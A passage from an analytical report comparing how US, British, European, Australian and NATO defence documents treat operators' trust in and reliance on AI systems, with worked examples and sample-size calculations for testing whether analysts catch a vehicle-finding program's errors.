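- To act, they depend on how the designers divided tasks between people and machine, on usability and on the quality of training.

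Trust is therefore half of one of the framework's 13 concepts. The framework describes it as a belief that people can depend on the system in *any* situation, especially a vulnerable or uncertain one. This is a poor goal for most systems. For example, an analyst who believed this about the vehicle-finding program would be wrong whenever there was fog.

Under the framework, trust is properly calibrated when users' reliance on a system matches its performance. This treats trust, an attitude, as the same thing as reliance, a behaviour. The overworked air-defence operator who distrusts the software but accepts all its labels would count as trusting it. Porter and Fealing found almost no link between trust scores and their measure of reliance.

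The word "matches" is also too loose. In the earlier worked example, the operator deferred to the aid nine times in ten, which matched its 90% accuracy, yet the team did slightly worse than the aid alone. A useful comparison has to set reliance against the correctness of each output.

The recommended action is better than the definition. Test strategies should measure trust across operational conditions and compare it with the system's performance in each. A tester who did this for the vehicle-finding program would get separate results for fog and clear weather, and would see whether analysts trusted it equally in both.

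Several of the other concepts would help explain a bad result. Testers should find out whether users know the system's limits, and whether their mental models let them predict what it will do. They should measure how explanations affect decisions and mission performance, which would show whether an explanation was misleading people. They should also assess training with representative troops rather than engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. An engineer who built the vehicle-finding program would know to doubt it in fog, so a trial with engineers could make the training look much better than it is.

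The office lists behavioural tests, surveys or interviews that testers could use for each concept. It acknowledges that several concepts need new survey scales and that no ready-made measures exist for explanations or emergence.

### Trust as a reason to test early

The guidebook for AI-enabled systems, published in February 2025, is also advisory. Its main reason for testing calibrated trust during development is that later changes can be expensive. Developers often settle a system's design together with its concept of employment, which describes how a force will use it. If testers discover late that crews trust the system too much or too little, the design and the concept may both need to change.

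Some of this work can begin before developers have chosen a model. Suppose a headquarters wants software that proposes convoy routes, with one officer approving 50 routes an hour, or one every 72 seconds. Testers could give officers mock routes, some with obvious faults, and see whether the officers catch the faults in that time. If they don't, the plan needs to change, however good the eventual software is. In a guidebook that has no legal force, the Department of Defense says that where operators' trust affects how well a system works, the concept of employment "must be carefully designed to support proper calibration".

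The guidebook lists trust, trust calibration, automation bias and bias against algorithms among the human metrics for a team, but it sets no acceptable range for any of them. According to the guidebook, metrics for the team as a whole are still evolving and should cover how members see the situation, hand tasks over to one another, and share resources such as attention.

According to the guidebook, testers need to know whether the team decided for valid reasons as well as whether the outcome was good, because a test can cover only a small part of what a system will meet in service. For instance, an analyst who accepts a correct marking after checking the image gives better evidence about future missions than one who accepts it out of habit, even though both get the same score on the test.

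A table of issues that affect official approvals also lists operator trust, next to explainability, under the verification, validation and accreditation of machine-learning models. Accreditation is the official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific use, and a binding instruction requires it for models that support the department's decisions. In principle, an accrediting official could therefore withhold approval because operators trust a model too much. But the guidebook does not specify what evidence of trust the official should see or what result would justify refusal, so the official would have to decide.

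When the guidebook came out, the manual for joint military requirements did not list trust as mandatory. It listed four mandatory performance parameters (force protection, survivability, sustainment and energy) and two mandatory attributes (interoperability and exportability). This is weak evidence against a trust requirement, since the list also omits understandability and controllability, and individual programmes add their own requirements.

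The guidebook also advises that using AI is a design choice and should not itself be a capability requirement. A requirement for "trust in the AI" would fit poorly with this advice, because it would no longer apply if the developers found a way to do the job without AI. A requirement about how crews use the whole system would still apply.

### Trust as the commander's business

The guidebook for autonomous systems, which followed in September 2025, states that it "is not a directive". It applies to systems that act physically, such as unmanned vehicles, and excludes aids that only advise a human, so it would cover an armed drone but not the vehicle-finding program.

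Of these documents, this one comes closest to the outcome view. In it, the Department of Defense describes trust as personal and says it varies with experience, education, training and personality. It describes trustworthiness as a feature of the system, which testers can measure more objectively. A trustworthy system must first of all perform effectively. It must also be safe, secure, reliable, available, maintainable and understandable, report problems it cannot handle, and let people take control when something goes wrong. This list includes all five properties.

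The guidebook therefore assigns testers to establish how trustworthy the system is and whether its interfaces tell each group of people what they need to know. Military leaders manage the personal side of trust through education, training and operations. This division is sensible for a supplier but riskier for the force. If testers report only on the machine and commanders assume that people will trust it, there may be no one checking whether they do.

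The guidebook claims only that establishing trustworthiness "helps to establish human trust". This is weaker than the outcome view's premise that warranted trust follows from the five properties, because something can help to establish trust without being sufficient for it. The weaker claim also fits the experimental evidence better.

Nor does the guidebook leave trust untested. It recommends methods for measuring how people and autonomous systems perform together, and expects the results to enable "appropriately calibrated trust". What testers should look at depends on the human's role:

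- If a human must approve each action, they should check that the interface lets that person make an informed decision.
- If a human only supervises, they should check that the system detects problems and raises an alert, and that the person responds effectively.
- If no human takes part, they should check that the system works reliably within its commander's intent.

The first two are about what people do with the information they get, so they are closer to tests of reliance than of trust. A single system may move between all three roles during a mission, so testers should also cover the transitions. The guidebook describes a case in which analysts examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network before its flight tests. They found that some procedures for handing control between human and machine were ambiguous. Even a pilot with an appropriate level of trust in the aircraft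 could therefore have been unsure whether the human or the machine was in control.

The guidebook acknowledges that these methods have limits. It describes models and measures of human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature", and says testers need more than questionnaires about how users feel. Many current metrics rely on single-use test cases that do not treat people and machines as partners. The methods also assume that people respond predictably, which may not hold under stress, and validating measures of trust will take significant investment. These limits are a reason to hesitate before making trust a condition of acceptance, even for those who support the idea in principle.

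### Human oversight without a decision point

Even a good measure of trust or reliance has little effect if no decision depends on it. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked for decisions that depend on such measures in the software acquisition pathway, the department's main route for buying software. They traced two hypothetical programmes through the pathway's planning phase. One uses AI to combine imagery, radar and signals intelligence and recommend targets to a human operator. The other uses conventional software to plan fuel-efficient flights.

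They then read the policies that would govern both programmes, as they stood in November 2025, and rated the policies' support for five concerns. "Explicit" meant that a policy gave direct instructions, assigned a role, or set a trigger for a decision. "Partial" meant that the guidance was relevant but too vague for programmes to apply consistently.

| Concern | Support for the AI targeting programme |
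|---|---|
| Testing and assurance of the AI | Explicit |
| Data governance and data rights | Partial |
| Cybersecurity and traceability | Partial |
| Managing the system over its life | Partial |
| Human oversight | Partial |

Lugo and Davis found meaningful guidance on human oversight, covering accountability, limits to intended use and keeping the system governable. Much of it is in supplementary documents such as the 2022 strategy. The pathway itself does not build these expectations into the plans a programme must write, the reviews it must pass, or standard decision criteria.

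Suppose a trial of the targeting programme showed that operators accepted three in five of its wrong recommendations. The testers could report this, but the pathway does not specify which review must consider the result or how bad it must be to delay a release. Hawley's account of the Patriot suggests that such vague requirements can be met too easily, since officials considered "positive human control" satisfied by little more than a person at the controls.

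Only one of the two authors had direct experience of defence acquisition, and that author assigned all the ratings, so there was no second set to compare. The programmes were also hypothetical, and a capable programme office might fill the gaps on its own. Oversight is also broader than trust, so a "partial" rating for oversight is not a rating for trust.

The 20 principal documents behind the ratings do not include Manual 5000.101, although it applies to AI-enabled systems on every acquisition pathway. Adding it would strengthen the case that policy requires testers to look at how people use AI. It probably would not change the rating for oversight, because Lugo and Davis found that a decision point was missing, and the manual's list of things to evaluate does not include one.

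They recommend an AI branch of the software pathway, with more specific content in the plans programmes must already write. A requirement for trust or appropriate reliance would produce more measurements, which a programme could note and set aside unless a named review had to act on them.

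## How British, European, Australian and NATO documents treat trust

Defence ministries outside the United States mostly treat trust as a result of good practice. The British and Australian policies each list five principles for AI, none of which is trust, and neither policy makes operators' trust a condition for accepting a system. However, British staff must write requirements about a system's users and set acceptance criteria for those requirements, so they could include one about how operators rely on the system. A 2020 Australian research report listed trust separately, but the 2026 policy did not keep it.

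### What binds British staff

The main British text is the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936 Part 1. It applies to the ministry's staff at every stage from early research to disposal. It also covers large language models and reinforcement learning, both of which the American test manual excludes.

In this directive, "must" marks a compulsory action and "should" marks good practice, which staff apply as far as they can. Even "must" allows some flexibility, because the cover note describes the directive as an "aiming point" whose supporting tools are still in development. A team that cannot yet comply has to understand the risk and plan how it will do so.

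The second part of *JSP 936* contains guidance. According to a training site's entry, it includes a toolkit for assessing ethical risk and is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it tells teams how to measure trust.

### Trust as a product of five principles

The five principles come from the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe and Responsible* (2022):

- **Human-centricity:** staff assess the system's effects on people, good and bad.
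- **Responsibility:** identified humans are accountable for what it does.
- **Understanding:** the relevant people understand the system and its outputs well enough.
- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible reduce unintended bias and harm.
- **Reliability:** the system is demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

In the 2022 paper, the ministry promises assurance to colleagues, industry and society, "thereby demonstrating trustworthiness". In the foreword to the 2024 directive, it goes further and predicts that embedding the principles will "cultivate trust" in AI. The foreword is not binding and was produced with the help of an AI system, but the ministry repeats the idea in the main text, where it says that adopting the principles is key to developing trust among operators, system owners and the public. This claim is the fourth premise of the outcome view, and the ministry offers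 no evidence for it.

The UK Ministry of Defence adds that trust means building reliable systems that stay under meaningful human control, not giving up all control to AI. On that reading, reliability and controllability already cover almost everything "trust" means.

In a passage on allies, the ministry treats trust as something to increase, arguing that processes that raise it between partner nations remove "uncertainty and hesitancy" and let decision-makers move faster. This helps when the hesitation is groundless, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 would have done better to hesitate.

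The directive sets a more careful rule for "dependable", the word in its title. Dependability is how much a user can rely on a system to operate safely, securely and correctly in a given context, and confidence in the system "must be commensurate with the reliance placed upon it". Suppose one headquarters has an analyst check every marking from the vehicle-finding program, while another sends the markings straight to its artillery. The second relies on the program far more, so it needs far more evidence.

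This rule sets the evidence required according to the planned reliance, whereas calibrated trust means that operators adjust their reliance to how good the system is. If the analyst in the first headquarters gets bored and stops checking, the analyst will be relying on the system more than the evidence supports, and nobody will know unless someone is monitoring the analyst.

### Duties concerning users

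The directive's strongest provisions on people are in its section on human/AI teams. Projects must use human-centred design, a method that starts from users' needs and involves users in design and testing. Among other things, they must:

- identify the users and their characteristics
- develop human-factors requirements, with acceptance criteria, for the project's documents
- involve users in developing and testing the system, including after developers retrain it

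The second duty matters most for the dispute over trust. A project could use it to require that trained analysts reject at least three in four of the program's wrong markings in fog, which would be a requirement for appropriate reliance with a pass mark. But another project could require only that the on-screen text be legible at arm's length, and that would also be a human-factors requirement with an acceptance criterion. Teams won't easily find an example to copy, because the ministry's general human-factors process does not specifically address AI.

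Projects must also analyse how they divide functions between people and AI in every mode of operation, partly to understand what part humans play in keeping the system safe. If a safety argument assumes that analysts will catch the program's mistakes, this analysis should reveal that assumption. The directive does not spell out the further step of testing whether analysts do catch them.

When an AI system advises an operator, staff *should* identify the operator's other sources of information. One analyst might have the program's markings, the raw drone video and a scout's report, while another has only the markings. The program has much more influence over the second analyst, even if both feel the same about it. The ministry recommends including this influence in the risk analysis and warns that believable but wrong outputs from language models may mislead operators. The experiment by Kim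 and colleagues, in which fluent explanations drew people towards wrong answers, supports the warning.

### Calibrated trust as an aim of training

The directive mentions calibrated trust only in connection with training. The ministry calls appropriate training "critical" for helping users calibrate their trust under different uses and conditions. It also calls it "essential" that training include unusual cases that put the team under stress and make it fall back on other ways of working. The directive defines two words, and neither "critical" nor "essential" is one of them. The next paragraph uses a defined word, saying that the analysis of training needs "should include consideration of" users' need to calibrate their trust, so the directive formally recommends considering it.

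This advice is sensible, but it covers only the training itself. Suppose a school trains 40 analysts on foggy images, and afterwards they still accept 60% of the program's wrong markings in fog. The school has followed the ministry's advice, and no provision on training requires anyone to measure the result.

The ministry goes further in one binding sentence. It suggests collaborative training, in which humans and AI learn from each other's behaviour. Where this happens, assurance of each team's overall behaviour "must be provided on a case-by-case basis". Supporters of a separate trust requirement also want the team itself to be assured. However, the ministry's duty applies only to teams that train this way. If twelve crews each train an assistant that adapts to them, the ministry needs assurance for twelve teams, but the rule doesn't cover a vehicle-finder that stays the same for everyone.

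British training material also treats trust as part of the principle of understanding, under which it places *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card produced with Dstl. The card defines trust as an intention to accept vulnerability and takes up Roff and Danks's worry that soldiers cannot know an adaptive weapon as they know a comrade. It links this worry to the directive's provisions on qualified staff, transparent design and continuing evaluation. It also raises the question of how much trust is enough but suggests no level. The card expresses the hope that transparency will build trust between operator and machine, which is optimistic given the experiments on explanations. Kainos, a technology firm that worked with Dstl on the principles, reports that the principle of understanding also led teams to draft model cards and trust statements.

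### Verification, assurance and approval

The ministry defines validation as showing that the AI meets the user's needs, but its compulsory rules on verification and validation do not mention how users respond to the AI. They cover only the AI itself. Teams must demonstrate it across its intended operating conditions, including at their edges, and show that it behaves safely when inputs fall outside those conditions. After an update, they must test old behaviours as well as new ones.

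The section on assurance has the same gap. Where AI replaces human work, the ministry accepts the argument that the risk is no greater than before, and gives route planning as an example. Suppose human planners propose 2 dangerous routes in every 100, and so does the software. A second officer used to catch half of the dangerous routes, so 1 in 100 got through. If that officer assumes the software is usually right and now catches only a quarter, 1.5 in 100 get through. Convoys are then in more danger even though the software is no worse at planning than the people it replaced.

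Each use of AI needs a rating for ethical risk, which determines who must approve the use, up to the ministry's second most senior official or, in exceptional cases, ministers. If severe harms are occurring, staff must halt development or deployment until they can manage the risk. Misplaced reliance on AI could in principle require approval at a more senior level or a halt.

However, the UK Ministry of Defence bases the level of approval on residual risk, the risk that remains if the controls are in place and work as intended. A human check is one of the most common controls. A project can lower its risk rating by listing "an analyst confirms each target" before anyone has measured how often analysts confirm wrong targets. A reliance trial would be useful even under the outcome view, because it would test a control that the rating depends on.

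The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) records that each of its component organisations nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to provide oversight after the directive came out. Contracts seem to be further behind. The directive requires staff to monitor performance in service "at an appropriate rate", but *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, finds that this duty has not yet become concrete contract terms.

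*AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) reviews the directive's requirements and identifies eight areas of difficulty in applying them, including human-AI interaction and the adequacy of evidence and argument. According to PulseAugur's summary, *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, the paper concludes that the directive is a foundation that still needs methods, guidance and organisational capability. The review is based on the text of the directive, not the experience of projects that have tried to follow it. Still, the duty to write acceptance criteria for human factors fits the paper's conclusion well, because the directive requires teams to have such criteria but doesn't explain how to choose them.

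### The practitioner's handbook and the Model Arena

In 2026 the Defence AI Centre, the ministry's hub for AI, published the *AI Practitioner's Handbook* to help teams and suppliers apply the directive. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, an article for the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that under the handbook suppliers should consider usability, effectiveness, the need for training and "end-user acceptability". They should also write model cards, short records of a model's purpose, performance, risks and limits, and system cards, which do the same for the whole system.

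Acceptability is related to trust but is a poor substitute for calibrated trust. Users may find a system very acceptable because it saves them from checking. The cards are more useful for calibration, provided the information reaches operators. A model card that records a 40% detection rate in fog gives an instructor a specific limitation to teach. According to Whittaker, the handbook also groups the people involved into business, technical and user roles, and says teams should include all three when they test a system.

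The same centre runs the AI Model Arena, a platform on which suppliers' models compete on defence tasks. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* names four scoring categories: performance, reliability, robustness and security. Two of these, reliability and security, are among the five properties. The Arena has no category for the other three (understandability, controllability and safety) or for trust.

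The Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. In September, the UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invited suppliers to enter software that detects military objects for a swarm of autonomous drones. In the first stage, which uses a dataset, the ministry judges how the models perform instead of relying on written proposals. Suppliers who reach the second stage work closely with military users to understand the problem, so users help to shape the software. However, the notice does not make users' reliance on the software part of the competition.

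The model that scores best on its own may not be the best one for advising people. The operator in the earlier example labels vehicles correctly 80% of the time. Suppose that when the operator and a model disagree, the operator accepts 80% of the model's right labels and rejects 80% of its wrong ones. Model X is right 90% of the time, but all its errors are on vehicles that the operator also gets wrong. Model Y is right 85% of the time, and its errors are independent of the operator's.

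team accuracy with X = 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.88

team accuracy with Y = 0.68 + 0.17 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.912

X would score higher on accuracy, but the team would do better with Y. Even if the operator always deferred to X, the team would reach only 90%.

The Arena's design has a good practical defence, because it can assess up to 100 models at once and trying each with 20 operators would take 2,000 sessions. The ministry also describes it as a first sift before more thorough testing, but the risk is that Y never reaches that stage. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence*, a letter of June 2026, calls for an "urgent and decisive step change" in adopting AI. Tests that need trained crews are slow, so they are an obvious target for cuts.

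### The European list of properties

The European Defence Agency presents its 2025 white paper, which is not policy, as "food for thought" for EU defence ministries and industry, and as a reference for future research. Ten of its sixteen named authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, so firms that would have to meet any future requirements helped to write it.

An annex breaks trustworthiness down into properties, each with a definition and, where possible, metrics. Its chapters on systems engineering, security and safety contain 27 entries, none of which is trust.

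| Chapter | Entries | Entries with some metric | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems engineering and software | 19 | 17 | Reliability, explainability, controllability, robustness |
| Security | 3 | 3 | Confidentiality, data integrity, availability |
| Safety | 5 | 0 | Self-protection, autonomy, certification |

A further chapter covers the data that developers use, with properties such as completeness, consistency and balance.

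The empty column for safety weakens the argument that trust should not be a requirement because it has no agreed metric. The same reasoning would exclude every safety property in this annex. However, engineers can still use hazard analysis to assess safety, and no method as well established exists for trust.

The European Defence Agency does not propose a measurable metric for every attribute. For resilience, it proposes the mean time to recovery, which a tester can measure. For traceability, it lists tasks such as keeping logs and implementing human oversight, which a team can complete without measuring anything. For controllability, it refers readers to two technical reports. It defines robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances", which no trial could establish.

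These chapters mention people's opinions in one place, where the possible metrics for governability include surveys of stakeholders about the system's transparency and accountability. The entry on explainability also mentions users, but it confuses trustworthiness with trust when it states that explainability is supposed to generate more trustworthiness "from the user perspective".

The European Defence Agency's white paper covers human factors in a separate chapter, between testing and ethics, with its own table of requirements. *Human Factors*, another annex, uses a case study to follow AI's effects through each level of a socio-technical system (people, organisations and technology working together) and argues for including multiple stakeholders throughout the design. The European texts therefore support one point made by those who want a separate trust requirement, that a list of machine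 properties is incomplete. This doesn't establish whether the missing part is trust, workload, training or something else.

In the European Defence Agency's *Toolkits and Frameworks*, trustworthiness is the end product of a ten-step development process. The annex criticises developers for training and testing models on a few curated datasets without considering later tasks and users. The white paper also recommends more runtime assurance, which means checking a system while it operates. If a force also recorded what operators accept and reject during those checks, it could detect gradual changes in how much they rely on the system while it is in use.

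Much of the European vocabulary comes from civilian sources. Eight of the systems-engineering entries cite ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms, and the term "interpretability" comes from a civilian checklist for trustworthy AI. The British directive similarly recommends civilian standards where possible, and military standards for what is different about defence.

### The Australian trust facet and what replaced it

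*A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt and colleagues, 2020), a research report from Australia's defence science organisation, divides its subject into five facets: responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The guiding question for trust is how AI can be trusted. The report puts trust on the same level as the other four facets rather than treating it as their result.

The report offers three tools that cover all the facets. Teams work through a checklist and record ethical risks in a matrix, and contractors on riskier projects write a plan for meeting their legal and ethical obligations. These documents can show that a team considered trust and assigned someone to deal with its risks, but it would take a trial to show that operators trust a system as much as it deserves. Listing trust as a separate facet therefore makes teams less likely to overlook it, but falls well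 short of setting a requirement that a tester could verify.

Current policy, the Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), requires lawful use, controls in proportion to the risk, and five principles: accountable, bias and harm mitigation, explainable, human-centric, and reliable and secure. Of the five facets of 2020, only trust has no counterpart in this policy. Law is now a separate requirement, responsibility has become accountability, governance has its own chapter, and traceability is part of the explainable principle.

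The department does not explain why it left out trust. It based its principles on Australia's civil ethics framework and its policy for AI in government, and its list of related documents does not include the 2020 report. The department may therefore have started from a different list of principles without deciding against trust.

The word still appears in the introduction, where the department calls public trust "critical" to gaining the benefits of AI. This is the trust of citizens, who do not see target markings, and the policy does not require evidence of it. For operators, the explainable principle requires AI to be able to "meaningfully accommodate human-machine interactions", which is too vague to test.

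The policy is stricter about accountability. At each stage of a system's life, one identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, is responsible for it. That officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them before handing the system to a successor. The officer must also choose a suitable control model, such as having a human approve each action or only supervise, and ensure that users have training and support in proportion to the risk. If analysts routinely accept the program's errors, a named person was responsible for preparing them. But the officer could sign off the training without knowing whether it worked, since the policy requires "robust" testing and evaluation without mentioning how users rely on the system.

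### NATO's principles and its planned certificate

NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use for AI in 2021. The personal website amahmud lists six principles: lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. Trust is not one of them either. The British ministry describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's.

Governability has the most to do with operators. As reproduced by the European Defence Agency, it calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction". It must also be possible to spot and prevent effects that nobody intended, and to switch off or disengage a system that misbehaves. These two conditions are close to controllability. The call for appropriate interaction could cover over-reliance, but no one could test it without a definition of "appropriate".

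That definition might come from certification. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence reported that NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, to turn the principles into requirements that someone can verify. A certificate based only on the six principles would cover operators mainly through the phrase about human-machine interaction. Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard's interviews suggest that different services within a single country mean different things by trust, and the certificate would face the same problem. NATO could certify for the whole alliance that a target-recognition program finds 90% of vehicles in clear weather, and this would hold for any army using it in the same conditions. To certify that crews rely on the program appropriately, NATO would have to name the crews and their training.

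### The documents side by side

The American texts give the most attention to measuring users' trust or confidence, while the British directive is more definite about writing acceptance criteria for human factors. The table includes the main American documents for comparison.

| Document | Date | Status | Role given to trust | Evidence demanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Manual 5000.101 (US) | 2024 | Binding on testers | Users' confidence is one item to evaluate | Data on confidence and on reactions to unexpected behaviour, with no pass mark |
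| Guidebook for AI-enabled systems (US) | 2025 | Advisory | Calibrated trust is a critical area for developmental testing | Measures of trust and automation bias, with no acceptable range |
| Guidebook for autonomous systems (US) | 2025 | Advisory | Personal, and managed by commanders | Tests of trustworthiness and of how people and systems perform together |
| JSP 936 Part 1 (UK) | 2024 | Binding on ministry staff, with tailoring | A result of the principles, and an aim of training | Human-factors requirements with acceptance criteria, but none specifically for trust |
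| AI Practitioner's Handbook (UK) | 2026 | Guidance | Acceptability to users is one consideration | Model cards, system cards and repeated assurance reviews |
| AI Model Arena (UK) | Live since 2026 | Tool for sifting suppliers' models | None | Scores for performance, reliability, robustness and security |
| White paper on trustworthiness and annexes (EU) | 2025 | Food for thought | Not in the engineering, security or safety lists; human factors are separate | Suggested metrics for most properties, but none for safety |
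| A Method for Ethical AI in Defence (Australia) | 2020 | Research report | A facet of its own | Checklist, risk matrix and, for riskier projects, a contractor's plan |
| Policy settings for responsible use (Australia) | 2026 | Department policy | Public trust is an aim; operators' trust is absent | Testing, documented risks and limits, and trained users |
| Principles of Responsible Use (NATO) | 2021 | Agreed principles | Not among the six | None specified for trust; certification standard in development in 2024 |

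## What a testable requirement would say

A specification or assurance case could deal with operators' trust in four ways. It could cover only the machine, set a minimum score on a trust questionnaire, set a minimum rate of appropriate reliance, or claim that a named group's confidence in the system is justified. The samples below apply each approach to the invented vehicle-finding program.

| Wording | Sample sentence | Who can meet it |
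|---|---|---|
| Performance | "In daylight and clear weather, the program shall find at least 90 of every 100 armoured vehicles in view. It shall warn the analyst when visibility falls below 500 metres." | The supplier |
| Trust score | "After the standard course, analysts shall give the program an average score of at least 5.5 out of 7 on TOAST." | The supplier and the force's instructors |
| Reliance | "After the standard course, analysts shall reject at least 80% of the program's wrong markings in cases they would have judged correctly alone." | The supplier and the force's instructors |
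| Justified confidence | "The brigade's operations officers have sufficient confidence, for the reasons in Annex B, that the program finds at least 90 of every 100 armoured vehicles in the brigade's area in clear weather." | The assurance team, if the evidence exists and the officers accept it |

Testers can verify the performance wording by running the program on images that were not used to develop it. A supplier could game the requirement by tuning the program to the images the supplier expects in the test, or by making the warning so sensitive that it sounds constantly and analysts ignore it.

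A requirement worded in terms of performance can still take account of users. The *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) offers requirements that developers can adapt to their own systems. A force might, for example, require the program to show its confidence beside each marking. An inspector can check that in a minute, but the check doesn't show whether analysts take notice of the number.

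Testing the trust-score wording takes only a questionnaire after a trial, but the pass mark of 5.5 is arbitrary, as any pass mark on such a scale would be. A supplier could reach it by giving an impressive demonstration or by holding the trial on clear days.

Another option is to score the machine instead of its users. Perry (2026), a US Air Force officer, wants commanders to treat trust "as a metric" in *Trust but Verify: The Character, Competence, & Control of Large Language Models*. The paper compares language models by weighted scores for character, competence and control, which officers already look for in subordinates. Persuading users would not raise a model's score. But the score measures trustworthiness rather than trust, and strong competence can make up for weak control in a weighted total.

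Testers can verify the reliance wording in a trial with known right answers, but researchers have not settled on one measure. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) counted 13 studies that measured over-reliance and 8 that measured under-reliance. Nine used "relative self-reliance", which is close to the sample sentence. According to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), self-reliance is correct when a person's first answer is right and they keep it despite wrong advice from the AI.

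A supplier could game this wording by making the program's errors in the trial obvious. It could also pick the best analysts, or tell the analysts to expect mistakes. Independent testers should choose the images and the analysts, and write the briefing.

Under the justified-confidence wording, reviewers have to check whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the officers believe the claim because of that evidence. They could show each officer ten planned missions, three of them outside the tested conditions, and see whether the officer declines to use the program on those three.

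The main danger is weak scrutiny. In a policy brief on assurance for UK national security, Powell and Oswald (2024) warn that assurance can become a "rubber-stamping exercise" if the buyer does not examine the case closely. A supplier could leave the fog results out of Annex B, and officers under pressure to adopt the program might not ask for them. Kapusta and colleagues' framework carries a similar risk because developers could set undemanding criteria for confidence.

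### How many trials the reliance wording needs

Suppose the analysts' true rate is exactly 80%. The chance that they reject 14 wrong markings in a row is 0.8 to the power of 14, or about 0.044. If they do reject all 14, testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 80%. Thirteen would not be enough, because the chance would be 0.055. If the test allows one failure, it needs 22 cases:

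0.8²² + 22 × 0.2 × 0.8²¹ ≈ 0.048

Only some trials produce a case that counts. In the earlier worked example, the operator was right and the aid wrong 8% of the time. At that rate, testers need about 175 trials to get 14 cases and 275 to get 22.

Good crews can also fail these short tests. The last column of the table shows how often analysts with a true rate of 90% would pass.

| Cases that count | Failures allowed | Average number of trials needed | Chance that analysts with a true rate of 90% pass |
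|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 175 | 23% |
| 22 | 1 | 275 | 34% |
| 100 | 13 | 1,250 | 88% |

A supplier with a good product would probably insist on the longest test, even though it costs the most.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent, but they aren't if they all come from one operator. Suppose half of all analysts reject every wrong marking they could have caught, and the other half reject only 60%. The average is 80%, so the group should pass the 14-case test about 4% of the time. But if testers take all 14 cases from one analyst, they have a 50% chance of picking someone who is certain to pass. Taking one case from each of 14 analysts brings the chance of passing back to about 4%.

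When each analyst supplies several cases, the usual correction is to multiply the number of cases by:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of cases per analyst, and ρ measures how alike one analyst's results are. In this example ρ is 0.25, so five cases from each analyst would double the number of cases needed.

Planting extra errors would shorten the test but make analysts trust the program less than they would in service. If testers made the program wrong half the time, 40% of trials would count, so 14 cases would take only 35 trials, but the analysts would stop trusting it. They would then reject errors that they might accept in service, where the program is right nine times in ten and they have relaxed. Testers would do better to let each analyst work with the program at its normal error rate until their reliance settles, then plant one error and count only that case. This needs more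 analysts but keeps their trust close to what it would be in service.

Testers also need to know what an analyst would have decided alone. Asking people for their own answer before they see the program's changes how they treat its advice, as the meal experiment showed, so testers could instead have a separate group of similar analysts judge the images without the program. They could then plant errors only on images that nearly all of that group got right.

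Finally, a crew that ignored the program would reject all its wrong markings and pass. The requirement therefore needs a second sentence: "They shall also accept at least 80% of its right markings in cases they would have judged wrongly alone." Such cases make up 18% of trials in the worked example, so collecting 14 of them takes about 78 trials, and the same trials can serve both tests. A crew that just met both limits would be right 92.8% of the time by the earlier accuracy formula, compared with 80% alone.

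### New crews and software updates

A performance result still holds when a new crew arrives, because the program is the same, but a reliance result holds only if the new crew resembles the analysts in the trial. If testers drew a random sample from everyone who had passed the standard course, the result applies to next year's graduates of the same course, but not to reservists who took a two-day version. A claim about the brigade's officers no longer applies once they leave, so their successors need to see the evidence too.

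After a software update, the old reliance result may no longer apply, even if the program has improved. Suppose an update cuts the program's error rate from 10% to 5%. The analysts had learned to doubt markings near hedgerows, but the update fixed those errors and left errors of another kind. Repeating the test also takes twice as long, because only 4% of trials now count and 14 cases take about 350 trials. With a program that is right 99% of the time, they would take 1,750.

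The fewer mistakes a program makes, the more testing it takes to show that people can catch them. A force could reduce this testing by planting single errors, as described above, or by retesting only after updates that change the kind of mistakes the program makes.

### Jamming

The reliance test needs fewer trials under jamming. When the aid in the worked example fell to 60% accuracy, the operator was right and the aid wrong in 32% of cases, so collecting 14 such cases would take about 44 trials. The requirement must name jamming as a condition, because a crew's results in clear conditions are a poor guide to its results under jamming. Testers should not announce when the jamming starts, since noticing it is part of the task.

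However, reliance cannot make up for a fragile machine. *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), from the British AI security laboratory LASR, argues that human oversight can't always keep pace with spoofing and degraded data, and that the system itself must be robust. If the jamming corrupts the video as well as the markings, the analyst has nothing to check the markings against. The force would still need a performance requirement that covers jamming.

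Jamming can also cut the link between operator and machine. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues note in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) that direct control often depends on a continuous, high-bandwidth connection. They propose that commanders treat autonomous systems somewhat like subordinate units, giving them an intent and limits and letting them decide locally. A drone working this way out of contact produces no outputs for anyone to accept or reject. The commander's key decision is whether to launch it, so a trial would have to test whether commanders do so only when conditions suit it.

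### A language model with many uses

Perry lists uses for language models at every stage of military planning, including summarising orders, suggesting courses of action, simulating the enemy in a wargame and drafting annexes. No single reliance rate could cover all of these, because an officer who is good at spotting an invented fact in a summary might still miss a weak assumption in a plan.

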